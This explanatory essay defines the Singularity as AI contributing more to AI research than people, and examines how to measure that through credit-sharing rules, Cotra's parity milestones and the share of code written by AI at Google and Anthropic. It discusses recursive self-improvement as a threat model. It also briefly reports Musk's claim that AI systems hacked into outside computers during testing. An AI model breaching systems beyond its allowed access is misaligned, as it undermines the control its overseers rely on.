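# Defining the Singularity as the point where AI contributes more to AI research than people do, and measuring it

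## What the definition says and where it comes from

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point after which technology changes faster than people can follow. Most definitions describe a loss of control or understanding. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity*, for example, describes technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, surpassing human control and understanding. Such a loss is hard to observe and even harder to quantify. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Popular Science that the idea is difficult to study empirically because it has no consistent definition.

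A narrower definition puts the Singularity at the point, here called the contribution threshold, where AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. In principle, people could observe this happening, because AI's share of the work could pass one half on a particular date. The definition contains no claim about machine consciousness, general intelligence or the fate of humanity. It also doesn't specify what "contribute" means, and most of the difficulty is in deciding that.

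### The basic vocabulary

AI research means the research and engineering that improves AI systems, from choosing ideas to running the training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted at length in the newsletter article *The Runaway AI Train*, describes the job as a cycle of reading the literature, coming up with a question or idea, writing an experiment to test it, and interpreting the result. All of this happens on computers, so he expects AI to automate it without needing robots or laboratories.

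His description leaves out much of a laboratory's work, including collecting and cleaning training data, keeping a cluster of processors running, monitoring training jobs and deciding what is worth doing. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. How broadly AI research is defined can affect when AI crosses the contribution threshold, because a broad definition includes more routine engineering, and AI may well do more than half of that work long before it makes more than half of the decisions about goals.

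An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A language model alone only responds to a prompt, so engineers make an agent by running the model in a software loop that feeds the results of each step back in as the next prompt. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) treats this dependence as a reason to deny that the Singularity has begun, since nothing happens inside the model without the loop and the prompt. That seems a fair point about minds, but it has little bearing on how much of the research AI does, because a laboratory that supplies the loop still gets the work done.

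Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, which then build better ones, with little or no human work. Much of the interest in the contribution threshold comes from the suspicion that passing it would start this process.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion with no reference to AI. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life. He wrote that the trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. His account is one sentence long, and he doesn't mention machines that design machines or any mechanism beyond general acceleration.

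The mechanism behind the Singularity comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits his 1965 paper with originating the concept, though Good's own phrase was "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

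Good's condition is much stronger than AI contributing more than half of the research. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), ultraintelligent machines design *all* the later ones. The argument doesn't cover a period in which machines do sixty per cent of the design and people do the rest, which is when AI would cross the contribution threshold.

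Vernor Vinge gave the event its present name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He quoted Ulam and Good, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

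In the essay, Vinge imagines how the Singularity might fail to arrive. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and "the intellectual runaway" would never come. So he treated the automation of research and design as decisive, though he never said what fraction had to be automated. He also describes another route to the Singularity, intelligence amplification, in which people working closely with computers become superhuman as a team. He thought this route was probably much easier than pure AI. If he was right, it is harder to say who contributes more, because people and computers do the work together and somebody must choose a rule for dividing the credit.

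### Bostrom's crossover

The closest ancestor of the definition is in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post from the same year, sets out the relevant chapter. Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how little each unit of that effort achieves. It rises steeply when people try to improve human minds through diet and public health, because the easy gains come first. It might be very low for a while for a machine that can read, because people have already written down so much that the machine could learn.

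The optimization power that improves an AI system can come from outside the system or from the system itself. The crossover is the point beyond which improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". Bostrom expected recursive self-improvement to follow, because a smarter system is better at making itself smarter.

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper critical of Bostrom, put this into symbols. He writes I for intelligence and splits optimization power into αI, the system's own contribution, and β, the contribution of outsiders such as a team of researchers. With recalcitrance fixed at a constant k, the equation becomes

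dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

Benthall does not mark the crossover on this curve, but it must lie where the two contributions are equal, αI = β, or I = β/α. Suppose the outsiders supply 10 units of effort and the system supplies one unit for every point of its intelligence. Total effort is then 19 units at 9 points, 20 at 10 points, and 21 at 11 points. The system's share reaches one half at 10 points, and nothing else happens there. The feedback loop was already running weakly at 1 point. Percentage growth slows slightly as the system passes 10 points, because the outsiders' fixed 10 units add proportionally less as its intelligence grows.

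So in the simplest version of Bostrom's own model, growth is smooth through the crossover. Benthall goes further, arguing that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to a linear pace. A system could then pass the crossover without an explosion. He also notes that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, so nobody can measure a real system and tell which side of the crossover it is on.

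*Superintelligence 6* illustrates the idea with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees search the web for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. Their next improvements then arrive 1.0005 times as fast, a negligible feedback effect. If Google also drove its employees' cars, provided their food and organized their thoughts, and then made all of these services 10% better at once, its staff might become nearly 10% more productive. The post suggests that Google would then have reached the crossover.

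The Google example shows how the crossover differs from the contribution threshold. The crossover counts employees' effort as the project's own, so Google could reach it with people doing all of the thinking. The contribution threshold counts that same effort as human work, which AI's contribution has to exceed. The two measures also treat outside help differently. In a toy model in the same post, a project that starts at one tenth of the world's size and takes help from the world doesn't reach the crossover until it has grown as large as the world. The contribution threshold counts research done by any AI, including a competitor's model that a laboratory relies on heavily.

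AI may also pass the contribution threshold before it reaches Bostrom's crossover, which he placed somewhere above human-level intelligence. It could do most of the work in AI research while remaining well below human level at other things. Bostrom concluded that the passage from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. *Superintelligence 6* does not accept his argument. It says the most controversial step is the assumption that if progress is rapid before the crossover, either it will explode or the crossover is close.

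### A definition without a canonical text

No standard text defines the Singularity as the point where AI contributes more to AI research than people do. People use the idea more often than they write it down, and the closest written statements all differ from it in some way.

*The Runaway AI Train* quotes an "operational definition of singularity" from Jim Fan, a research scientist at the chip maker Nvidia: "we are not truly done until transformers start to research the next transformer." (A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models.) By itself, this would be satisfied by a transformer that contributes one useful idea to the next one. But Fan goes on to describe complete automation, in which a model reads papers, curates data, manages the processors, monitors the training and selects its own offspring, all "without human babysitting". His definition therefore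 covers the beginning and end of the automation of AI research, but does not mention the halfway point.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, came closer to this definition while arguing against the idea of a singularity. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026), he says that the point at which people improve AI mainly by having it code and optimize itself is "certainly a thing slowly arriving", but he doesn't think it deserves the name. He says people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since they first had compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions.

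### Four events that share a name

Crowcroft and Fan are partly talking about different things, and so are many others who argue over whether the Singularity has come. At least four events go under the name:

- AI begins to help with AI research. If compilers and automatic optimizers count as help, something like this happened decades ago.
- AI does more than half of AI research. This is the contribution threshold.
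- AI does all of AI research, with no person needed at any stage. Good's argument assumes this. So does Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, who believes that end-to-end automation is on its way and calls it a Rubicon, with a nearly unforecastable future on the far side. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.
- Progress speeds up without limit. In the strict mathematical version each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, and by the end of the fourth the quantity is infinite, unless physics intervenes. Ordinary exponential growth, with its constant doubling time, never reaches such a date.

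None of these guarantees the next. If a project needs 100 days of human work and AI does 60 days' worth instantly, AI has done more than half the work, but 40 days remain. The project runs two and a half times as fast, which is a large gain but far from a runaway. The human pace stops mattering only when AI takes over all the remaining human work. Even then, experiments take time to run, and new ideas may get harder to find.

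The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides any singularity hypothesis into three components: a quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The contribution threshold specifies only a value of the quantity, which is AI's share of the research. The claims about acceleration and discontinuity need separate evidence.

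### The claims of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity," Axios reported. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, had been saying so since January and said again that summer: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful and spoke of "standing in the foothills".

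In these statements, neither Altman nor Musk names a quantity or a value that it has passed. Axios defines the Singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is the weakest of the four events. The same article reports that the industry has yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement. A reader could accept every fact in the article and answer either yes or no to whether the Singularity has happened, depending on which event the word refers to.

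As evidence, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics, according to Live Science. Crowcroft blames the hacking on badly isolated test environments and sees no sign in it of anything like superintelligence. Even if one accepts all of Musk's evidence, proving new theorems shows that a model is capable, and may make it more likely to be useful in AI research, but doesn't show what fraction of that research the model is doing.

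The critics, too, mostly use other standards. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, takes the Singularity to mean a step beyond human-level general intelligence and calls the claim that AI has passed it "laughable". He does offer a test, a list of ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. But a system could fail the screenplay task and still do most of the work in an AI laboratory.

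Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that you are at a critical point is not evidence that you are. He thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. His argument is a strong objection to Altman's remark, which reports little more than that feeling. It is a weaker objection to the contribution threshold, because a threshold of one half doesn't depend on where the observer is on the curve, provided that someone can define what it is half of.

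## What it means for AI to contribute more than people

A joint result is easy to divide into shares when the contributors work independently, but much harder when they don't. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Richard Lewontin, a geneticist writing about genes and environment, concluded that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single result each one produced.

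AI research includes both separate and joint contributions. If an agent fixes one bug while an engineer fixes another, their contributions are separate. But when an agent runs an experiment that a person thought of, and the person then interprets the result, the finding depends on both of them.

Anyone who claims that AI contributes more than people therefore has to choose a rule for dividing the credit. The main candidates are the share of effort, the counterfactual contribution and the Shapley value.

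### Share of effort

The share of effort is the fraction of the total work that people and AI each put in. Measuring it requires a unit that suits both people and agents, and a log of who worked on what. Such a log is not always available. For instance, laboratories can't trace every line of code to its author.

The choice of unit can determine whether AI counts as contributing more than people. Suppose an agent spends 2 hours on a job that would have taken an engineer 8, while the engineer spends 4 hours on something else. The agent contributed one third of the hours worked (2 of 6), but two thirds of the total if its job is counted as the 8 hours an engineer would have needed (8 of 12). Measuring by cost would give another figure, because an hour of an agent's time costs a different amount from an hour of an engineer's.

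Even a perfect log of hours would not measure how important each hour was. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI. He found that high-level planning, such as choosing a research direction, takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Coding and debugging take much longer, and his participants expected AI to take over those first. Some described working weeks in which capable agents could automate about half the hours, but one warned that the effect on research might be much larger or smaller than the share of hours automated.

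### Counterfactual contribution

A contributor's counterfactual contribution is the output that would be lost without them. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines it as the value of the world with the contributor minus the value of the world without them. To measure it for AI, a laboratory would need to know what its people would achieve without AI agents, perhaps by removing agents from some teams and comparing them with similar teams that kept them. To measure it for people, the laboratory would have to let the agents work alone.

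The losses from removing each contributor needn't add up to the total value of the work. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so removing either man would have lost nothing. Their counterfactual contributions add up to zero, even though calculus is very valuable. If two people each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000, removing either one would lose the whole project, so their contributions add up to twice its value.

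### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing joint output among contributors so that their shares always add up to exactly the total. To calculate it, we suppose that the contributors join a project one at a time, and we record how much output rises as each one joins. We repeat this for every possible order, and each contributor's share is the average of their increases. Sempere explains that the rule also gives nothing to a contributor who never makes a difference, and equal shares to interchangeable contributors. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each get half the credit for calculus.

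The rule needs more data than the other two because it uses the output of every combination of contributors. Two contributors have four combinations, including the empty one, but ten have 1,024.

### One laboratory, several answers

Suppose a laboratory's people would make 10 improvements a year without agents, its agents would make 2 a year without people, and the two together make 30.

The laboratory makes 30 improvements. It would make only 2 without the people, a loss of 28, and 10 without the agents, a loss of 20. The losses add up to 48, which is more than 30, because each side makes the other more productive.

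The Shapley value averages each group's contribution over the two orders in which the groups can join. If people join first, they contribute 10 improvements and the agents then add 20. If agents join first, they contribute 2 and the people then add 28. People therefore average (10 + 28) / 2 = 19 and agents average (2 + 20) / 2 = 11, so people contribute more by this measure.

Yet adopting agents raised the laboratory's output from 10 improvements a year to 30. The agents added 20, twice what people would achieve alone, so two thirds of the output wouldn't exist without AI. By this measure, the laboratory has passed the contribution threshold.

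| Comparison | People | Agents | AI ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 10 | 2 | No |
| Loss from removal | 28 | 20 | No |
| Shapley value | 19 | 11 | No |
| People's output alone, against what agents add to it | 10 | 20 | Yes |

The example doesn't determine the share of effort, because the four outputs could be the same whether the agents ran for a hundred times as many hours as the people worked or a tenth as many.

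With only two parties, the removal losses and the Shapley value always rank the same side higher. Each removal loss is the joint output minus what the other side makes alone, so removing the agents loses more output only if agents alone make more than people alone. The difference between the Shapley values, 19 − 11 = 8, equals the difference between the solo outputs, 10 − 2. If the joint output were 300 instead of 30, people would still be ahead by 8, with 154 to the agents' 146, even though AI would have made the laboratory thirty times as productive as people alone. By contrast, AI passes the before-and-after test in the last row as soon as people and agents together make more than twice what people would make alone.

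The before-and-after comparison gives the agents all the credit for the gains from working together. If the agents had come first, people would add 28 improvements to the agents' 2, and would look even more dominant than the agents do now. Because people did come first, the comparison is a reasonable way to describe how much AI has changed a laboratory's output, but it seems a poor way to settle which side contributes more.

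A weakness of the Shapley value is that the split depends on who counts as one party. Sempere gives the example of a charity that reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated, which leads to 500,000 more vaccinations. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them indispensable, the charity gets only about 45,000.

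The same thing happens in the laboratory. Its 30 improvements consist of 10 that people could make alone, 2 that agents could make alone, and 18 that need both. The Shapley value divides the 18 equally among the parties needed. Suppose the agents are three systems, one that writes code, one that runs experiments and one that checks results, and none of them achieves anything without the other two. The 18 then splits four ways, into 4.5 each. People get 14.5 and the three systems together get 15.5, so AI crosses the threshold only because the agents are counted as three parties instead of one. Splitting the people instead into researchers and engineers, where neither group can achieve anything without the other, shifts the result the other way, to 22 for people and 8 for agents.

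### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has turned the removal test into three milestones for automating any economic sector. A sector reaches *adequacy* when it would still produce some output after all the humans were removed. It reaches *parity* when removing all the AIs would slow its progress more than removing all the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would increase productivity.

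Cotra illustrates adequacy with farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but by 100% without people, because no machine would plant or harvest anything. Farming therefore hasn't reached adequacy, despite centuries of mechanisation. She points out that the two losses don't have to add up to 100%, since people and machines complement each other.

The laboratory in the example has passed adequacy, because its agents alone make 2 improvements a year. It has not reached parity, because removing the people would cut output by 93%, while removing the agents would cut it by 67%. If people alone still made 10 improvements a year, and people and agents together still made 30, the agents would reach parity once they could make more than 10 alone, and supremacy once they could make more than 30.

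Cotra also defines "full automation" of AI research as the point where the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In the example, the agents would need to make more than 22.5 improvements a year by themselves. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity and admits that the 25% is arbitrary.

Parity is probably the clearest published definition of the contribution threshold. It specifies what to compare and gives neither side credit for arriving first, but it is very difficult to measure. In the same 2026 post, Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that if agents replaced all the people, progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, though, and she expects that nobody will notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to agents that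 could barely manage it. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. Her forecasts have been too slow before. In March 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

The test also leaves open whether the company would spend the departed people's salaries on more agents or keep the number of agents fixed, and the two could give quite different results. Nor does it set a length, which also matters. Agents that can finish the experiments already under way might do well for a month but badly over a year, once they needed new ideas. People who lost their agents would probably do worst in the first weeks and then adapt.

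The laboratories already hold some of the data that would help. METR, which evaluates AI systems, says in its note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they had released a lot of useful figures over the previous six months but could release many more.

A METR experiment gives a rough idea of what agents do alone. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR set six models to work independently, with up to $10,000 to spend, on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but it calls this figure very uncertain. The models started from the competition's 78th record, which came after nearly two years of work, most of it by people. The experiment therefore shows what agents can add to human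 work, not what they would achieve in a field without people.

### Average and marginal contributions

All the comparisons so far concern each side's total contribution. A laboratory deciding whether to hire another researcher or run more agents cares about the marginal contribution, meaning how much another researcher or more agents would add. The side that contributes more in total can be the one that would add less at the margin.

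Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, show how. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent works faster but can reach only the fraction λ (lambda) that hang low. If people put in effort x_H and find apples at rate r_H, and agents put in x_A and find them at rate r_A, then

apples remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

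The first term is the low apples, which both sides pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low. In a season, people find half of whatever apples are on the tree, and agents find 90% of the low ones. People alone would pick 50 and agents alone would pick 54. Together they would pick 77 rather than 104, because both would have found some of the same low apples. Removing the agents loses 27 apples and removing the people loses 23, so the agents have passed Cotra's parity test. The two losses add up to 50, less than the total of 77, whereas in the laboratory they added up to more than the total.

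Of the 23 apples left on the tree, 20 are high and 3 are low. Another season of human work would find half of the 23, or 11.5, while another season of agent work would find 90% of the 3 low ones, or 2.7. So the agents have contributed more than the people, but the next season of human work would find about four times as many apples as the next season of agent work. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. In their model, a laboratory with a growing budget spends on agents until the easy improvements run low, then spends all additional money on people.

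They find some support for this in the speedrun. Over 77 records, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, and only four of the recent records are tagged as having had help from AI systems. Two AI contributions they examined improved the speed by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a new method people contributed for adjusting the model during training, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. A simple count of records would give Muon and a 1% gain equal weight.

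The model is deliberately simple, and its assumption that the apples don't grow back makes agents look less valuable at the margin. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery opens up room for agent discoveries, and that more capable models can reach higher. If new low apples appear as quickly as agents pick them, the marginal value of agents could stay high indefinitely.

### One laboratory or the whole field

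Cotra's "full automation" test applies to the company in the lead. A single company makes the test easier to pass, because after it fired its staff, its agents could still read papers and copy methods from people everywhere else. For the whole field there would be no outside people to learn from. (Bostrom's crossover raises a similar question about where a project ends and the outside world begins.)

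AI's share of research across the whole field can also be quite different from its share at the leading laboratory. Suppose the leading laboratory does 10% of the world's AI research and its agents do 60% of that, while agents do 20% of the research elsewhere. Agents then do more than half of the leader's research but only 24% of the field's, which is less than halfway to the one-half threshold.

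Whether to use the figure for one laboratory or for the whole field depends on the purpose. If the worry is that one laboratory will get far ahead of its competitors, its own figure matters most. But a laboratory's improvements don't translate directly into progress for the field. If two laboratories would each have found the same method a month apart, removing either one would delay the field by at most a month, however valuable the method was.

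### Who gets the credit for an agent's work

Suppose an engineer writes one sentence of instructions and an agent works on the task for a week. The agent supplies nearly all of the effort. But if the agent would have done nothing useful without the instruction, and the engineer wouldn't have attempted the task alone, then each has a counterfactual contribution equal to the whole result. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

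Human teams face this problem too. Owen mentions students who carry out an adviser's project idea, and journals have authorship rules partly to settle such cases. The scale is larger with agents because one person can direct many of them at once. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* divides the skills of AI research into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. If agents do all the engineering and people choose all the experiments, AI will contribute more by a count of tasks, but people will contribute more by a count of decisions.

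In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is choosing worthwhile directions and turning vague concerns into precise questions. He therefore expects the returns to senior people with good judgment to rise sharply as the cost of carrying out research falls. If he is right, people's marginal contribution could grow while their share of the effort shrinks.

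Suppose the people who built the agents count as a third party, and the agents could do nothing without them. In the laboratory example, the credit for the 18 joint improvements is then split equally among the research staff, the builders and the agents, and the agents share credit for their 2 solo improvements equally with the builders. The research staff get 16, the builders 7 and the agents 7, so the total for people rises from 19 to 23. If the builders got all the credit for their agents' work, AI's contribution would always be zero and could never pass the contribution threshold.

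It seems more sensible to count only current work than to credit people with everything done by the agents they made, since the second rule would also credit a researcher's discoveries to her teachers. Making today's agents would then be background, like educating researchers. Building the next generation of agents is current work, so it counts as AI research whether people or today's agents do it.

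### Compilers and other older automation

Compilers and programs that search for good hyperparameters did part of the work of AI research long before agents existed. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the size of each training step, that someone would otherwise choose by hand before training begins. Owen discusses the search for them as part of AutoML, the full automation of well-defined steps in machine learning, and says its success comes largely from methods older than neural networks.

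Counting ordinary software such as compilers as AI would make some measures meaningless. Without compilers, researchers would have to write machine instructions themselves and would surely produce less than half as much, so software would have passed the before-and-after test decades ago. It would still fail the parity test, because a compiler alone makes no improvements. "People alone" should probably mean people with the ordinary software they had before language models, and AI's contribution should include only what it adds to that.

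Some recent systems are hard to place on either side of this line. Google's AlphaEvolve combines a language model that writes code with an evolutionary search, a much older technique that keeps the best candidates and varies them. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made a kernel (a small program for a core calculation) used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. One could credit the gain to the language model, to the search, or to the engineers who decided what to optimise. The gain also may not count as AI research, because Owen's definition leaves out the creation of new numerical primitives, the basic calculations from which larger programs are built, and a faster kernel comes close to being a new primitive.

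## The share of code written by AI

Measuring a share of effort requires a unit of work and a log. Code comes closer to having both than most research work does, because programmers keep a dated record of every change. This is probably why AI companies so often quote the share of code written by AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that put this share at 75% or more.

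### How companies compute the share

A change to a program passes through several stages, and a company can measure AI's share of the code at any of them. The programmer first types characters in an editor or accepts characters that an AI tool suggests. She groups related changes into a commit, a saved step she can later undo. She then puts one or more commits into a pull request to ask colleagues to review the work. If they approve, they merge it into the shared codebase.

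Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* gives a formula for the first stage:

AI share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The denominator leaves out pasted text. An engineer who accepts 700 characters of AI suggestions, types 300 and pastes 1,000 from an old file gets an AI share of 70%, although AI wrote only 35% of what she added. The formula also doesn't account for suggestions that she accepts and then deletes.

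Counting merged code solves the second problem, since deleted suggestions are never merged. But the company then needs a way to identify which code AI wrote. Keystroke logs don't help, because agents edit files directly. Some agents sign their commits as co-authors, and some companies label the pull requests that AI wrote. Code with neither a signature nor a label usually counts as human-written.

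Here too, the share depends on the unit counted. If people merge nine pull requests of 20 lines each and an AI agent merges one of 820 lines, AI has written 10% of the pull requests and 82% of the lines.

### The figures from Google and Anthropic

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's code, according to ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code is now AI-generated*. He added that engineers reviewed and accepted this code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* treats the human review as more interesting than the percentage, because Google has extensive automated testing and still let no AI code ship without a person's approval.

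Google's figure rose to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. In *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), a post on the blog of the coding-tool company Roo Code, Google's Paige Bailey says a figure of just over 50% covers code that engineers check in, that passes review and that nobody rolls back. This is a much stricter measure than counting accepted characters. Google doesn't appear to have said whether its three figures share a unit. Its published formula is for autocomplete and can't account for a file that an agent writes from scratch, so the company may well have changed its method. The rise is probably real, but I wouldn't fit a curve to the three figures.

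Anthropic's series has only two points but a clearer definition. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

Neither Google nor Anthropic reports a separate figure for AI research code. Google's codebase includes search and email, and Anthropic's includes the services it sells to customers. AI's share could be higher or lower in the code that improves models.

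### Why Anthropic quotes both 80% and 90%

Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while its measured figure is "more than 80%". Reporters have used both figures, even when covering the same essay, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

According to a footnote, the two figures differ partly because the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the measured figure covers only lines merged to production. The software that attributes lines to Claude also has gaps, so it misses some of Claude's work. The lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files that other programs generated automatically, so people didn't write all of those lines either.

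The share depends on which lines are counted and whether they are attributed correctly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code and its software attributes 820 of them to Claude, giving a published share of 82%. Of the other 180, Claude wrote 40 that the software missed, a program generated 60, and people typed 80. Crediting Claude with the missed lines and excluding the generated ones raises the share to 860 of 940, or 91%. If Claude also wrote 480 of 500 lines in scripts that never reached production, counting those scripts raises the share to 93%.

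The looser definition has some merit for measuring AI research, because a script that tests an idea and then gets thrown away is closer to research than most production code is. But the 90% figure is an estimate by executives, whereas the 80% figure comes from a log.

### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The 90% forecast was therefore due by September 2025 at the latest. As usually quoted, the forecast doesn't specify whose code he meant.

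If he meant all code, he was clearly wrong. The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Claude about the forecast after the deadline. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These estimates deserve little weight because they are a chatbot's reading of industry surveys, but nobody seems to have argued that the worldwide share was near 90%.

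Amodei defended a narrower version. He said that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes up this version as the charitable one and still judges it false. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

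Anthropic's later figure supports Redwood's judgment, at least for merged code. If Claude had been writing 90% of merged lines in autumn 2025, the company probably would not have reported "more than 80%" for May 2026. Amodei could still be right if he was counting scripts and experiments, but no public data would show whether he is.

Amodei's twelve-month forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code came true for some individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code for more than two months. The share for the whole company could still be much lower. Amodei was too early by months, or perhaps by a year or more depending on the definition, but he was right about the direction when Claude had only just begun to write more than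 a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

### Traces of AI in public code

Outsiders can't inspect the companies' logs, so researchers look for traces of AI in public projects on GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's open-source software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) explains several of these traces. GitHub's own agent opens pull requests from its own account. OpenAI's Codex works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and starts each branch's name with "codex/". Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the file's presence shows that someone on the project uses the agent, but not which lines it wrote.

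Adoption has risen quickly by these signs. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), by the same team, puts the share at 22% to 29% across 128,018 projects. Adoption is higher still among new projects, where *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents are ubiquitous in its sample and built a large proportion of the projects almost entirely. But a project counts as an adopter after a few agent commits, so most of these percentages measure how widely people use agents rather than how much of the code agents write.

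The volume of code has also jumped. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate. AI seems to be the only plausible cause of such a fast increase, but The Next Web reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million traceable commits a week, only 4.5% of public commits. Other agents, unsigned AI commits and private projects may account for the rest of the increase.

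Code without a signature can still be judged by its style. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a neural network to recognise AI-generated Python functions and ran it on over 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. This method can detect autocompleted code and code copied from a chatbot, which leave no signature. Its accuracy depends on AI code continuing to look different from human code, which may not last as models change.

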